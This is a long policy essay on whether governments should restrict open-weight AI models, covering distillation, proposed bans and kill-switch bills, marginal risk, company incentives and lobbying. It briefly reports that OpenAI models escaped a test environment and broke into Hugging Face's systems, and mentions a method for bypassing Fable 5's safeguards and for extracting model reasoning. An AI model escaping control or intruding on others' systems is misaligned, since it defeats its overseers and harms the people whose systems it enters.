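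The law is unclear on whether distillation is theft. Mishcon de Reya considers breach of contract the strongest claim in most cases, since Anthropic's customers accept its terms of service. But those terms do not bind a company that never agreed to them, such as one that got the model's answers from someone else. Critics also object to this complaint coming from an industry that trained its models on other people's books. Anthropic paid a large settlement to authors after building a library of pirated copies.

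A legal restriction would also affect developers that do not copy on a large scale. The web is full of AI-written text, so a developer can train on a rival's outputs without meaning to, and would struggle to prove that it had not. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that advocates of open models fear restrictions even on models built independently. A closed laboratory at the frontier would have less to worry about because no rival has a much better model for it to copy.

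Anthropic has made distillation harder by technical means. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes the changes the company announced in October. Anthropic stopped users from editing a conversation's history, which had helped them extract the model's reasoning, and introduced a system to detect bulk extraction. It also banned tens of thousands of accounts. By its own figures, these measures cut the amount of reasoning outsiders could extract by 90% to 99%, with fewer than one false alarm in 1,000. They also cost Anthropic revenue and inconvenienced some legitimate customers.

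Such defenses threaten competition much less than sanctions do, because they do not stop anyone from publishing a model. They also put most of the cost on the company that wants the protection. David Sacks suggested that such defenses might make government action less urgent. By mid-October 2026, the government had not cited distillation as a reason to put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies.

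### Bans by country and a general ban

The bans now before Congress mostly concern what the government buys. The China FIREWALL Act, which two members of the House introduced on October 1, 2026, would forbid federal agencies to use open or closed models from "foreign entities of concern", or software built on those models. The Senate's draft of the annual defense bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten named Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Zhou notes that this ban extends to models that others derived from those companies' models by fine-tuning, distillation or merging.

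Suppose an American start-up sells contract-review software that runs on a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen. To win a federal customer, it would have to rebuild the software on another model. It could pay for a closed model or download an American open-weight one such as Beam, which Reflection AI released in October. The ban would therefore help American developers of both closed and open-weight models. But because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, the start-up might well choose a closed model.

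American customers could lose access to Chinese open-weight models even without an American ban. Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Beijing was considering restricting exports of Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models.

The most severe proposals would forbid open release above some level of risk. According to AI Frontiers, members of Congress from both parties have repeatedly proposed licensing only low-risk frontier models for open release, with criminal penalties for uploading or even downloading other models. Closed laboratories would not have to change anything, but an open-weight developer would have to either stop building models above the permitted risk level or keep their weights closed and find enough chips to serve all its customers itself.

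### Equal rules that only a closed model can meet

A law can have much the same effect without mentioning open weights. In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Anthropic showed in June that a closed laboratory can comply. An open-weight developer can shut down its servers and take the model off its website, but people can keep running the copies they have downloaded.

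The effect of a shutdown requirement on open-weight developers depends largely on which copies it covers. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down only the copies under their own control, which an open-weight developer could have done. If a law covered every copy, publishing the weights would itself violate it.

A duty to monitor use would be hard to apply to open-weight models. A cloud company that runs such a model for its customers can look for misuse, but nobody can monitor a copy on a private computer without some surveillance of that computer. A law could require monitoring only by whoever offers the model as a service. That would keep open-weight models legal, but attackers could avoid the monitoring by running their own copies.

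Developers may be able to meet a requirement for lasting safeguards in part. They can leave dangerous material out of the training data, which is harder for a downloader to reverse than training the model to refuse requests. Amodei has pointed to research on modular training by Anthropic and the company AE Studio as another possibility. No method is currently dependable, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that it is unclear how effective safeguards for open-weight models will ultimately be.

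Supporters of equal rules reasonably argue that if a model is so dangerous that society must be able to stop it, a model that nobody can stop is worse. Exempting a developer because it gave up control would reward it for creating the problem. Similarly, a car must have brakes even if its design has no room for them.

Opponents answer that a brake rule applies to a known danger, while a shutdown rule might apply to any model above a size or revenue threshold. A shutdown rule could forbid publishing harmless models along with dangerous ones, and lawmakers might pass it without debating whether to ban open release. I think this objection is decisive against a low threshold.

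 A high one is easier to defend, provided that it covers only models whose open release would be unacceptable anyway.

Senate negotiators drafted a bill in September 2026 that would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The outline of a House bill, the SAFE AI Act, includes emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). An official who is unsure about a closed model can allow its release and reverse the decision later, but the release of an open-weight model can't be reversed, which is a reason to refuse in doubtful cases.

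### Amodei's three measures and Masnick's reply

Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration considered action against Chinese open-weight developers, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Many technology companies signed a letter defending open weights. Anthropic did not, and some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. In late July, its CEO, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement on Anthropic's website that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

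His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military dominance or repression. This fear has little to do with open release, since the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret for its army. His second fear is that criminals or terrorists will use a model for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and here he considers open-weight models potentially riskier than closed ones. But he sees no point in forbidding American businesses to use them, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Such a ban, he wrote, "would protect US AI companies from competition, but that has never been my goal."

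Amodei asked for three other measures:

1. The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling.
2. It should deter industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese laboratories build better models than their chips would otherwise allow.
3. All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should undergo safety tests before release, with an exemption for less capable ones such as those from start-ups and universities.

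None of these measures singles out open weights. Amodei wants to use tests to find out whether open models are more dangerous and whether developers can reduce the danger. He accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might agree because it has its own reasons to fear biological weapons.

Masnick replied that Amodei would keep open-weight models legal while removing the conditions that make good ones possible. He objected most to the measure on distillation. He argued that if tests catch dangerous capabilities however a model acquired them, "the distillation crackdown adds nothing on safety" and only hurts cheaper competitors. He agreed that safety testing is important but warned that a legal requirement could turn into expensive box-ticking that only the largest companies can afford. In *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, the software developer Xe Iaso (2026) said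 more bluntly that asking for what amounts to a ban is the same as asking for one.

The objection is most persuasive when applied to the three measures together. Chip controls would slow the Chinese laboratories that publish many of the best open-weight models, and action against distillation would remove their cheapest way to catch up. Tests might then block the release of the strongest remaining models. A start-up would still have the right to download a model and run it without depending on a supplier, but the available models would be much weaker.

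Masnick's argument about distillation works against Amodei's second fear but not his first. A safety test would not slow an army that trains a model in secret, but denying it the outputs of American models might. Amodei therefore has a reason for restricting distillation, though it is one of foreign policy. Mishcon de Reya similarly says that, in his wider argument about China, Amodei objects to the wrong state having advanced AI, not to states having it in general. A restriction with that purpose should apply to large operations linked to hostile governments, and does not justify stopping an American start-up from distilling a model.

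The disagreement over testing is narrower than it sounds. Mishcon de Reya calls Amodei's exemption for smaller developers "the right structure" but does not want AI laboratories to set the threshold alone. Amodei did not say in his statement what should happen to an open-weight model that fails. His November proposal to let an agency block dangerous models suggests that the agency could block such a model. Under that proposal, the choice of test would matter more to open-weight developers than the cost of taking it.

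### Marginal risk

To decide whether such a burden is justified, a regulator needs to know the marginal risk, which is the harm a model's release adds beyond what existing tools and information make possible. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing each open-weight release with existing tools and closed models. A model that only repeats what people can already get cheaply elsewhere adds very little risk.

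Suppose testers ask 100 novices to break into a practice computer network. With a search engine and ordinary software, 20 succeed. With the best open-weight model already available, 35 succeed, and with the new model, 38 do. The new model adds 18 successes compared with the search engine and ordinary software, but only three compared with what anyone can already download. Closed models belong in the comparison only to the extent that attackers can use them without being blocked.

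A limit is worth having if:

s × H > B

Here H is the expected harm that the release would add, s is the share of that harm the limit would prevent, and B is the value people would lose because of the limit, including the benefits of competition. Suppose H is $100 million a year and B is $50 million. If foreign developers are about to publish similar models, the limit might prevent only 30% of the harm, or $30 million, which is less than people would lose. If nobody else is close, it might prevent 90%, or $90 million, and would be justified.

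One weakness of this method is that the baseline rises with each release. If ten releases in a row each add three successes, none looks worth stopping, but together they add 30. Regulators can reduce this problem by also comparing each model with what was available on a fixed date. A single model's risk can also grow after release as people fine-tune it, so the *Framework* proposes triggers for repeating the assessment. It also finds that most current evaluations do not compare models systematically with these baselines.

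Any assessment of limits on releasing model weights has to include the attacks that open-weight models help to prevent. In July 2026, closed OpenAI models escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When the defenders tried to analyze the attack, closed American tools refused to examine the attacker's code. The defenders instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to review more than 17,000 actions, The Next Web reported. Limiting the release of GLM-5.2 would have hindered the defenders without stopping the attack.

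Amodei argued that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defense takes years. Software companies, by contrast, can sometimes fix a flaw within days. The same degree of openness could therefore make people safer in software but less safe in biology, which favors tests for specific dangers over a general rule about openness.

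The time between closed and open releases also affects marginal risk. The British institute puts open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, according to Uren, while *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* puts the gap at six to 12 months. Defenders can use this time to prepare. *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that AI would make biological attacks slightly worse before it made them catastrophic, and that governments would react to the first small attack. It concedes that such attacks may be too rare, and AI progress too fast, for this to work. A government that reacted late also could not recall models already in circulation.

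### The evidence since 2024

The US government studied whether to restrict the release of model weights before the current dispute began. President Biden's 2023 order on AI asked for a report on open-weight models from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Commerce Department. The NTIA considered three options: restrict the weights, monitor the risks and prepare to act, or accept and promote openness. In July 2024 it chose monitoring, having found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out permanently.

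Open-weight models have since become much more capable, and at least one developer has tried to make its own model less dangerous. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on October 23, 2026. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, and that its predecessor scored 33%. The removal therefore cancelled about a sixth of the improvement. Moonshot published the weights in November.

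These scores strengthen the case for testing open-weight models before release, since a voluntary precaution left most of the new ability in place. They do not measure how much risk the models add, because attackers may already have had other tools that were just as good. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* finds it unclear more generally how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

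Even a limit aimed at a real danger may make that danger harder to monitor. Gomes argues that if governments restrict open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative, users will turn to informal channels, foreign cloud companies or suppliers outside Western rules, and officials will know less about what people do with AI. He adds that poorer countries would be hurt most. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centers, and in nine of those the centers offer no AI chips, so a downloaded model is often the only alternative to a foreign service.

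His evidence for this displacement is mostly indirect. He cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, which shows that people evade chip controls but is weak evidence about limits on weights. He also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. But employees who ignore an office rule may be less willing to break a criminal law.

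The amount of use that would move out of regulators' sight probably depends on the size of the model. At one byte per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 8 gigabytes of memory and fits on a good laptop, where a ban would be hard to enforce. Beam has 501 billion parameters and would need at least seven of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips. Most people would have to rent those from a cloud company, which a government can regulate. A limit on open release would be easiest to enforce against the largest models, which also compete most directly with the closed laboratories.

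## Which companies gain and which lose

A limit on the largest open-weight models would most benefit companies whose customers might otherwise download one. Some of the biggest technology companies, however, earn money when customers download these models. Large technology companies' interests in open models therefore differ, depending on what each one sells and how closely the free models match paid ones.

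### How close the free models are

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 368. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had matched 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

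Other measures give a wider gap. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, compares results on 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train a model to do well on questions they have seen. All these figures exclude models that the closed laboratories have built but not released.

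The performance gap between open and closed models used to be much larger. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, averaged scores on four tests, with the best result of each period set to 100. Llama 2, an open model, scored 39.9 in 2023, far below the 75.7 of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, the open model DeepSeek-V3 scored 94.1, compared with 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Price is harder to compare. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, it charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. According to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026), the model came second to Claude Fable 5 on a test of office work, such as preparing spreadsheets and presentations from large collections of files. K3 met 51% of the test's criteria, compared with 56% for Fable 5. Moonshot conceded on its Kimi website that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

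But K3 cost $10.57 per task, about ten times as much as its predecessor and more than Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model that scored well below it. K3 took more steps than its rivals and produced a lot of text. Customers pay for every token, so anyone who looked only at the price per token would have overestimated the saving. K3 also needed nearly an hour per task, about two and a half times as long as Fable 5.

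Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is cheaper. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. A company that uses a billion input tokens and 200 million output tokens a month would pay $4,000 for Kimi and $8,000 for Opus. If Kimi needed twice as many tokens to do the same work, the company would save nothing.

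The open-weight model has one lasting price advantage. Once Moonshot has published Kimi's weights, other companies can host the model and undercut Moonshot, subject to its licence, whereas only Anthropic and its chosen partners can sell Claude.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, so a free model that does the same job replaces their main product. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes in his newsletter, Interconnects, that many people, himself included, still pay for the most intelligent model, but that the cost of a given task falls enormously once an open model can do it. A closed laboratory can therefore charge a premium for a new ability only until an open-weight model catches up. If a limit on open release lengthened that gap from three months to nine, the laboratory could charge the premium for three times as long.

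Anthropic is more exposed to open-source rivals than OpenAI. It earns most of its revenue from businesses, whose programmers can often switch to another model by changing a few lines of code. OpenAI has a huge consumer business in ChatGPT, and few ChatGPT users would think of renting a server to run a model.

If they cared only about profit, both should want a limit on open release set near the ability of the best open-weight models, along with action against distillation. Licensing would serve them less well because, although it would burden smaller rivals more, it would also let officials delay a closed laboratory's next model.

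### Amazon and the other cloud companies

A cloud company rents out computers, and a free model gives customers a reason to rent more of them. Economists call two products complements if people buy more of one when the other gets cheaper, as with printers and ink. In *Strategy Letter V* (2002), the programmer Joel Spolsky argued that a company should therefore try to lower the price of its product's complements.

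The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argued in 2025 that cloud companies benefit if computing power stays scarce, because they control the supply. It argued that they also benefit if models become more efficient, because they can then serve each customer at a lower cost and sell more.

Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic, which gives it a stake in closed models, but it also published the weights of Ergo on December 1, 2026. Running Ergo requires powerful chips, which Amazon rents out. Amazon therefore has reason to oppose limits on open release and, even more, any law that makes hosts liable for the models they carry. It also has reason to welcome security standards for data centers, since smaller cloud companies would struggle to meet them.

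### Microsoft's three interests

Like Amazon, Microsoft has an interest in renting out computers. Its cloud service, Azure, offers open-weight models from Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek alongside closed ones, and charges for the computing whichever model a customer picks. Microsoft does not publish its income from hosting open-weight models.

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI gives it the opposite incentive. A restructuring in October 2025 left Microsoft with about 27% of OpenAI, which also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Under terms the AI Now Institute described earlier that year, Microsoft was also entitled to 20% of OpenAI's revenue.

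Microsoft can gain from OpenAI's sales both as its supplier and as a part owner. Suppose OpenAI's customers pay $100 for work that takes $40 of computing, all rented from Microsoft. OpenAI keeps $60 before the cost of training, and Microsoft makes $10 in profit on the computing. If Microsoft owns a quarter of OpenAI, its share of the $60 is worth another $15, for a total of $25.

Now suppose the same customers switch to a free model on Microsoft's servers and pay only for the computing. Microsoft then makes $10. Customers will probably order more work because it is cheaper, but they would have to order two and a half times as much for Microsoft to make as much as it did before. Counting Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue would raise that multiple. Open-weight models can therefore hurt Microsoft when they take business from OpenAI, but they help it when they take business from its competitors,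 because a customer who leaves Google's Gemini for a free model on Azure brings Microsoft new profit.

Microsoft's third interest is its own family of models, MAI, which Suleyman's division builds. Microsoft introduced its first large MAI text model in August 2025 and kept the weights private. If these models become good enough to sell widely, free rivals will take sales from Microsoft. Until then, Microsoft benefits from cheap models from any source because it can use them in Copilot, its assistant for office software. Customers pay for the assistant and seldom care which model it uses.

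A limit on open release would help Suleyman's division at Microsoft and hurt Azure. Azure is by far the larger business, so Microsoft as a whole should oppose a general limit. Microsoft's 2023 proposal to license the data centers that run highly capable models suits its interests much better.

### Google and the leaked memo

Google sells advertising, cloud computing and access to Gemini. Free weights compete with the last of these and increase demand for the second.

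In 2023, a Google researcher thought the competition was already lost. In *We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI*, an internal memo that leaked that May, the researcher warned that volunteers were improving small models faster than Google could. Meta's first Llama model had leaked two months earlier, and people had learned to adapt it cheaply on ordinary computers. The researcher predicted that customers would not pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good.

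That prediction was half right. Open-weight models have since overtaken every closed model of 2023, but customers have kept paying for newer closed models. By spending more, the leading laboratories have stayed ahead for longer than predicted.

The memo leaked 12 days before Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, and people who accuse the closed developers of regulatory capture often cite it. It shows that someone inside a large AI company saw open models as a commercial threat before the licensing campaign began. But it was the opinion of one employee, who recommended that Google publish more of its own work and lead the open community, as it had with the Android operating system. The employee did not suggest asking the government for protection.

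Google publishes the weights of its small Gemma models but keeps Gemini closed. If it seeks profit, it should therefore prefer a limit on open release that applies only above a high threshold, which would cover free rivals to Gemini but exempt Gemma. Google needs such a rule less than OpenAI does, because it can offer Gemini to everyone who uses its search engine.

### Nvidia, Meta and the start-ups

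Nvidia sells chips to nearly every AI company, so it gains when more people run models, whoever built them. Open weights also make it less dependent on a few large customers. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all design their own AI chips and may come to need Nvidia less, while a university or mid-sized manufacturer that downloads a model does not have that option. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, wrote in July that "the world needs both frontier closed models and frontier open models" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*). A market with both would also be the best one for Nvidia, which has agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, a closed-model developer.

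Open-weight models can still hurt Nvidia if they need fewer chips or run well on Huawei's. In January 2025, after DeepSeek released a strong, cheaply trained model, Nvidia's shares fell by almost 17% in a day. The AI Now Institute notes that Amazon, Meta and Apple shares rose the same day. Investors seem to have expected cheap models to help companies that use them in other products. But one day's trading is weak evidence, and the news was as much about the cost of training as about the open weights.

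Meta earns its money from advertising and uses AI to make and place ads, so a free model lowers one of its costs without reducing its sales. When Meta published Llama, outside programmers also improved software that Meta uses itself. Meta's interest in free models can change, however. In 2026 it introduced Muse Spark but kept the model's weights private, and its interests will become more like OpenAI's as it earns more from selling access to such models.

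Start-ups that build software on open weights use the models as an input. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), Lambert expects open models to take a growing share of repetitive work, including many new AI applications. A start-up that processes invoices, for example, gains a lot from a low price and little from using the newest closed model.

Start-ups that train open-weight models have a different interest. A ban on Chinese models would help Reflection AI, the developer of Beam, and could hurt the invoice company.

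### What each company should want

These predictions assume that every company follows profit alone:

| Company | Main product | What free weights do to it | Rule it should favor | Rule it should oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic | Access to closed models | Replace it | Limit on open release, action against distillation | Official power to block closed models |
| Amazon | Cloud computing | Raise demand for it | Security standards for data centers | Liability for hosts |
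| Microsoft | Cloud computing and office software | Raise demand for both, but lower the value of its OpenAI stake | Licences for data centers | General limit on open release |
| Google | Advertising, cloud computing, Gemini | Replace Gemini, raise demand for cloud computing | Limit on open release with a high threshold | Limit low enough to cover Gemma |
| Nvidia | Chips | Usually raise demand for them | None of the main containment rules | Export controls |
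| Meta | Advertising | Lower its costs | Tests with a high fixed cost | Liability for what others do with its models |
| Start-ups that use open models | Software | Supply a necessary part | Tests for the largest developers only | Ban on Chinese models, general limit on open release |

The predictions for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia are the strongest because each company depends mainly on one kind of product. The prediction for Google is the weakest because a small change in how much the company earns from Gemini or its cloud business could reverse it.

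The table also helps in judging companies' public statements. If Nvidia defends open weights, that is weak evidence of its principles, because it has a financial reason to defend them anyway. Anthropic's opposition to a ban on open-weight models is better evidence of sincerity, because a ban would help its business.

### Can open models entrench large companies too?

In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (*Nature*, 2024), David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West disputed what critics of containment usually assume, that open models spread power. They accepted that people can reuse and adapt an open-weight model. But they argued that downloading one does not give people the data, workers or computing power to build the next, and that most will have to run the downloaded model on a large company's computers.

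Widder and his co-authors also looked at the software that developers use to build models. The two best-known packages, PyTorch and TensorFlow, began at Meta and Google. What outsiders build with these packages fits the two companies' systems, and the companies can adopt the improvements for free. Widder and his co-authors added that companies use the language of openness to argue for lighter regulation.

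The best open-weight models need a lot of computing power to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and at one byte each, the weights alone would fill 35 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips. At $2 an hour per chip, a start-up would pay $70 an hour, or about $610,000 a year, to keep a single copy running. At Moonshot's launch price, $70 buys about 4.7 million tokens of output. A start-up that needs fewer tokens than that every hour would save money by buying them from a company that hosts the model, but it would then depend on a supplier again.

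A customer who dislikes Azure's price for Kimi, an open-weight model, can run the same model on Amazon or with a small hosting company, which is impossible with a model that only one company sells. Open weights may therefore strengthen the cloud companies as a group while making it easier for customers to leave any one of them. Smaller models that run on a laptop don't need the cloud.

The paper's argument also complicates the simplest version of the charge that containment protects big technology companies. If open models strengthen Amazon and Microsoft, a limit on open release would take business away from two of the largest, though it could still entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Widder and his co-authors do not ask for such a limit. They conclude that openness alone will not break up concentrated power, and a government that shares their concern would have to address data center ownership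 directly.

### The order against Anthropic

In June 2026 the US government issued an export order against Anthropic, a closed laboratory that had warned about the dangers of AI for years. The order came three days after Claude Fable 5 went on sale and led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It was the first export control on particular AI models instead of chips, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*.

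Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives the company's side. It says the government's letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, gave no details of the security concern, and barred even Anthropic's own foreign employees from using the models. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It reviewed a demonstration in which the method had turned up a few minor, already known software flaws. Anthropic found that other public models could detect the same flaws without anyone bypassing their safeguards.

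Defenders of open weights make this same argument about marginal risk. The Next Web accused Anthropic of inconsistency for using the argument in June and then declining to sign the defenders' letter in July. But the article also acknowledged a real difference, which was that Anthropic wanted to keep selling a model it could still withdraw, not to publish one.

Within three days, about 100 cybersecurity leaders had called on the government to reverse the order. The Commerce Department lifted it on June 30 after reviewing the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). For 18 days, Anthropic's customers had a reason to try OpenAI's models, which the order did not cover, or an open-weight model that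 nobody could switch off.

The episode counts against the idea that government controls reliably favor closed laboratories, because an order aimed at one company helps its closed and open rivals alike. It is weaker evidence about the rules Anthropic wants, because Anthropic had not asked for this order. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported that, on the day of the order, the company still said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law. Anthropic was endorsing a power that had just cost it money, which suggests some sincerity. But a law with a defined process would also protect the company from another sudden order, so in this case its principles and its commercial interest both support such a law.

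## What lobbying disclosures and studies of influence show

Lobbying records and election donations give some evidence of whether AI companies have tried to get the rules that would serve their commercial interests. The companies are spending record sums to influence the US government, and most of the evidence about their aims suggests that they want weaker rules for themselves rather than strict rules that would hurt open-weight rivals.

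### Two forms of capture

Suppose Congress is considering a bill that would require safety audits of large AI models, and two companies each spend $1 million lobbying on it. The first asks for stricter audits because it expects a cheaper rival to fail them. The second asks Congress to drop the audits because they would be expensive. A critic could accuse either company of regulatory capture, but only the first is trying to use safety rules against a rival, which is what critics of containment allege. If the second company succeeds, its open-weight rivals avoid the audits too.

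A company can also ask for strict rules that apply to others. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) reports that Google, Microsoft and others pressed the European Union to regulate the businesses that build on general-purpose models instead of the models' developers. The heads of Google and OpenAI were publicly asking for more regulation in the same year. These requests are compatible, since a company can want more regulation of AI in general but less of its own work. But the rules would have applied mostly to the developers' customers and would have spared open-weight developers too, so I would count this as capture by weak rules.

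Another example in the same paper fits the charge better. Google's CEO, Sundar Pichai, cited the GDPR as a template for regulating AI, and some analysts suspected that he liked it because Google could comply more easily than smaller companies. Google gained ground just after the GDPR took effect, so the suspicion is reasonable, though unproven.

The evidence that companies use strict rules for regulatory capture would be better if a company had sought a costly rule and also opposed an exemption for small or open-weight developers. When Altman asked for licensing in 2023, he asked Congress to exempt those developers.

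### What each record can prove

Organizations that lobby the US federal government must file quarterly reports that give their total lobbying spending, the names of their lobbyists, the issues they lobbied on and often the specific bills. The organizations do not have to disclose whether they supported or opposed a bill, or how much they spent on each issue. A company that reports spending $3 million and lists taxes, immigration, privacy and one bill on open-weight models might have spent $5,000 or $2 million on that bill, and might have supported or opposed it.

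The European Union's transparency register lists each organization's yearly lobbying budget, the laws it is interested in and its meetings with senior officials, but the meeting entries usually give little more than the subject. Internal documents can add detail. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites documents obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying in Brussels. The group concluded from them that technology companies had weakened safety obligations in Europe and won exemptions for some of their main AI products.

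Public comments reveal more about a company's positions than lobbying disclosures do. When a US agency proposes a rule, it normally has to invite comments and consider them, and most agencies publish what they receive. In a comment, the company states its position in its own words, although it knows that reporters and competitors may read them.

Private conversations leave the least evidence. US law generally treats someone as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their work for a client, so a chief executive who phones the president does not usually have to register. Technology leaders called Trump before he put off his order on AI testing in May 2026, and the public knows about the calls only because journalists found out.

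Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) notes that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Larry Ellison of Oracle and the investor Marc Andreessen all sit on a White House advisory council on AI. None of the four runs a company that mainly sells access to a closed model. Andreessen's firm has invested in open-weight developers, so he shares Huang's commercial interest in keeping open release legal.

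### How much the companies spend

Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, counted $41.8 million in federal lobbying by 11 technology companies and their main trade associations in the first half of 2026, 10% more than a year earlier. The table gives recent quarterly totals for the main companies in the dispute. Meta's figure comes from Gold (2026), *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, Amazon's from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and the others from Issue One.

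| Company | Quarter of 2026 | Federal lobbying on all issues |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | July to September | $5.9 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | April to June | $5.3 million |
| Amazon | January to March | $4.4 million |
| Microsoft | April to June | About $3 million |
| Anthropic | April to June | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | April to June | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | April to June | $1.2 million |

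These totals do not separate lobbying on AI from lobbying on other subjects, let alone show how much concerns open-weight models. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) points out that the largest companies also lobby on content moderation, digital taxes, trade and privacy. Meta spends the most, but some of its lobbying is about children's online safety. According to Issue One, Meta tried to add legal immunity for technology companies to a Senate bill on that subject.

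Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) reports that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google spending the most. But that work can include copyright, data centers and government contracts, so the amount spent on lobbying about open-weight models is unknown.

Even total spending figures differ between sources. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026) puts Alphabet's 2025 lobbying at $13.1 million, while Issue One's figure, which Raw Story reported, is $16.62 million. The two counts probably treat subsidiaries or outside lobbying firms differently. The $3.5 million gap is about as much as Anthropic spent on lobbying in the first half of 2026, so anyone who mixes the two counts could find a trend that does not exist.

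Lobbying spending has grown fastest at the closed-model laboratories. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in previous years.

OpenAI and Anthropic have the most to gain from limits on open release, so this growth is what we would expect if the charge were true. A simpler explanation is that both companies started from almost nothing and Congress now has far more AI legislation to lobby on. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress. The Financial Times report describes the companies' aim as limiting regulation, including rules on data centers and advanced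 models.

The disclosures reveal little about the licensing proposals of 2023. Anthropic began federal lobbying only in March 2024, ten months after Altman's Senate testimony.

Money alone is also unlikely to get Anthropic the rules it wants. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia together spent nearly eight times as much on lobbying as Anthropic did. The four companies were lobbying on many other subjects, but they could easily outspend Anthropic on any bill they all opposed, even if Anthropic devoted all its lobbying to stricter AI rules.

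An outsider also can't work out a company's position from the lobbyists it hires. Issue One found that Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI paid for 324 lobbyists in that quarter, and that 31 of them worked for outside firms that represented at least two of the six companies. The same firm could therefore represent both Anthropic and Nvidia, although they disagree about chip exports.

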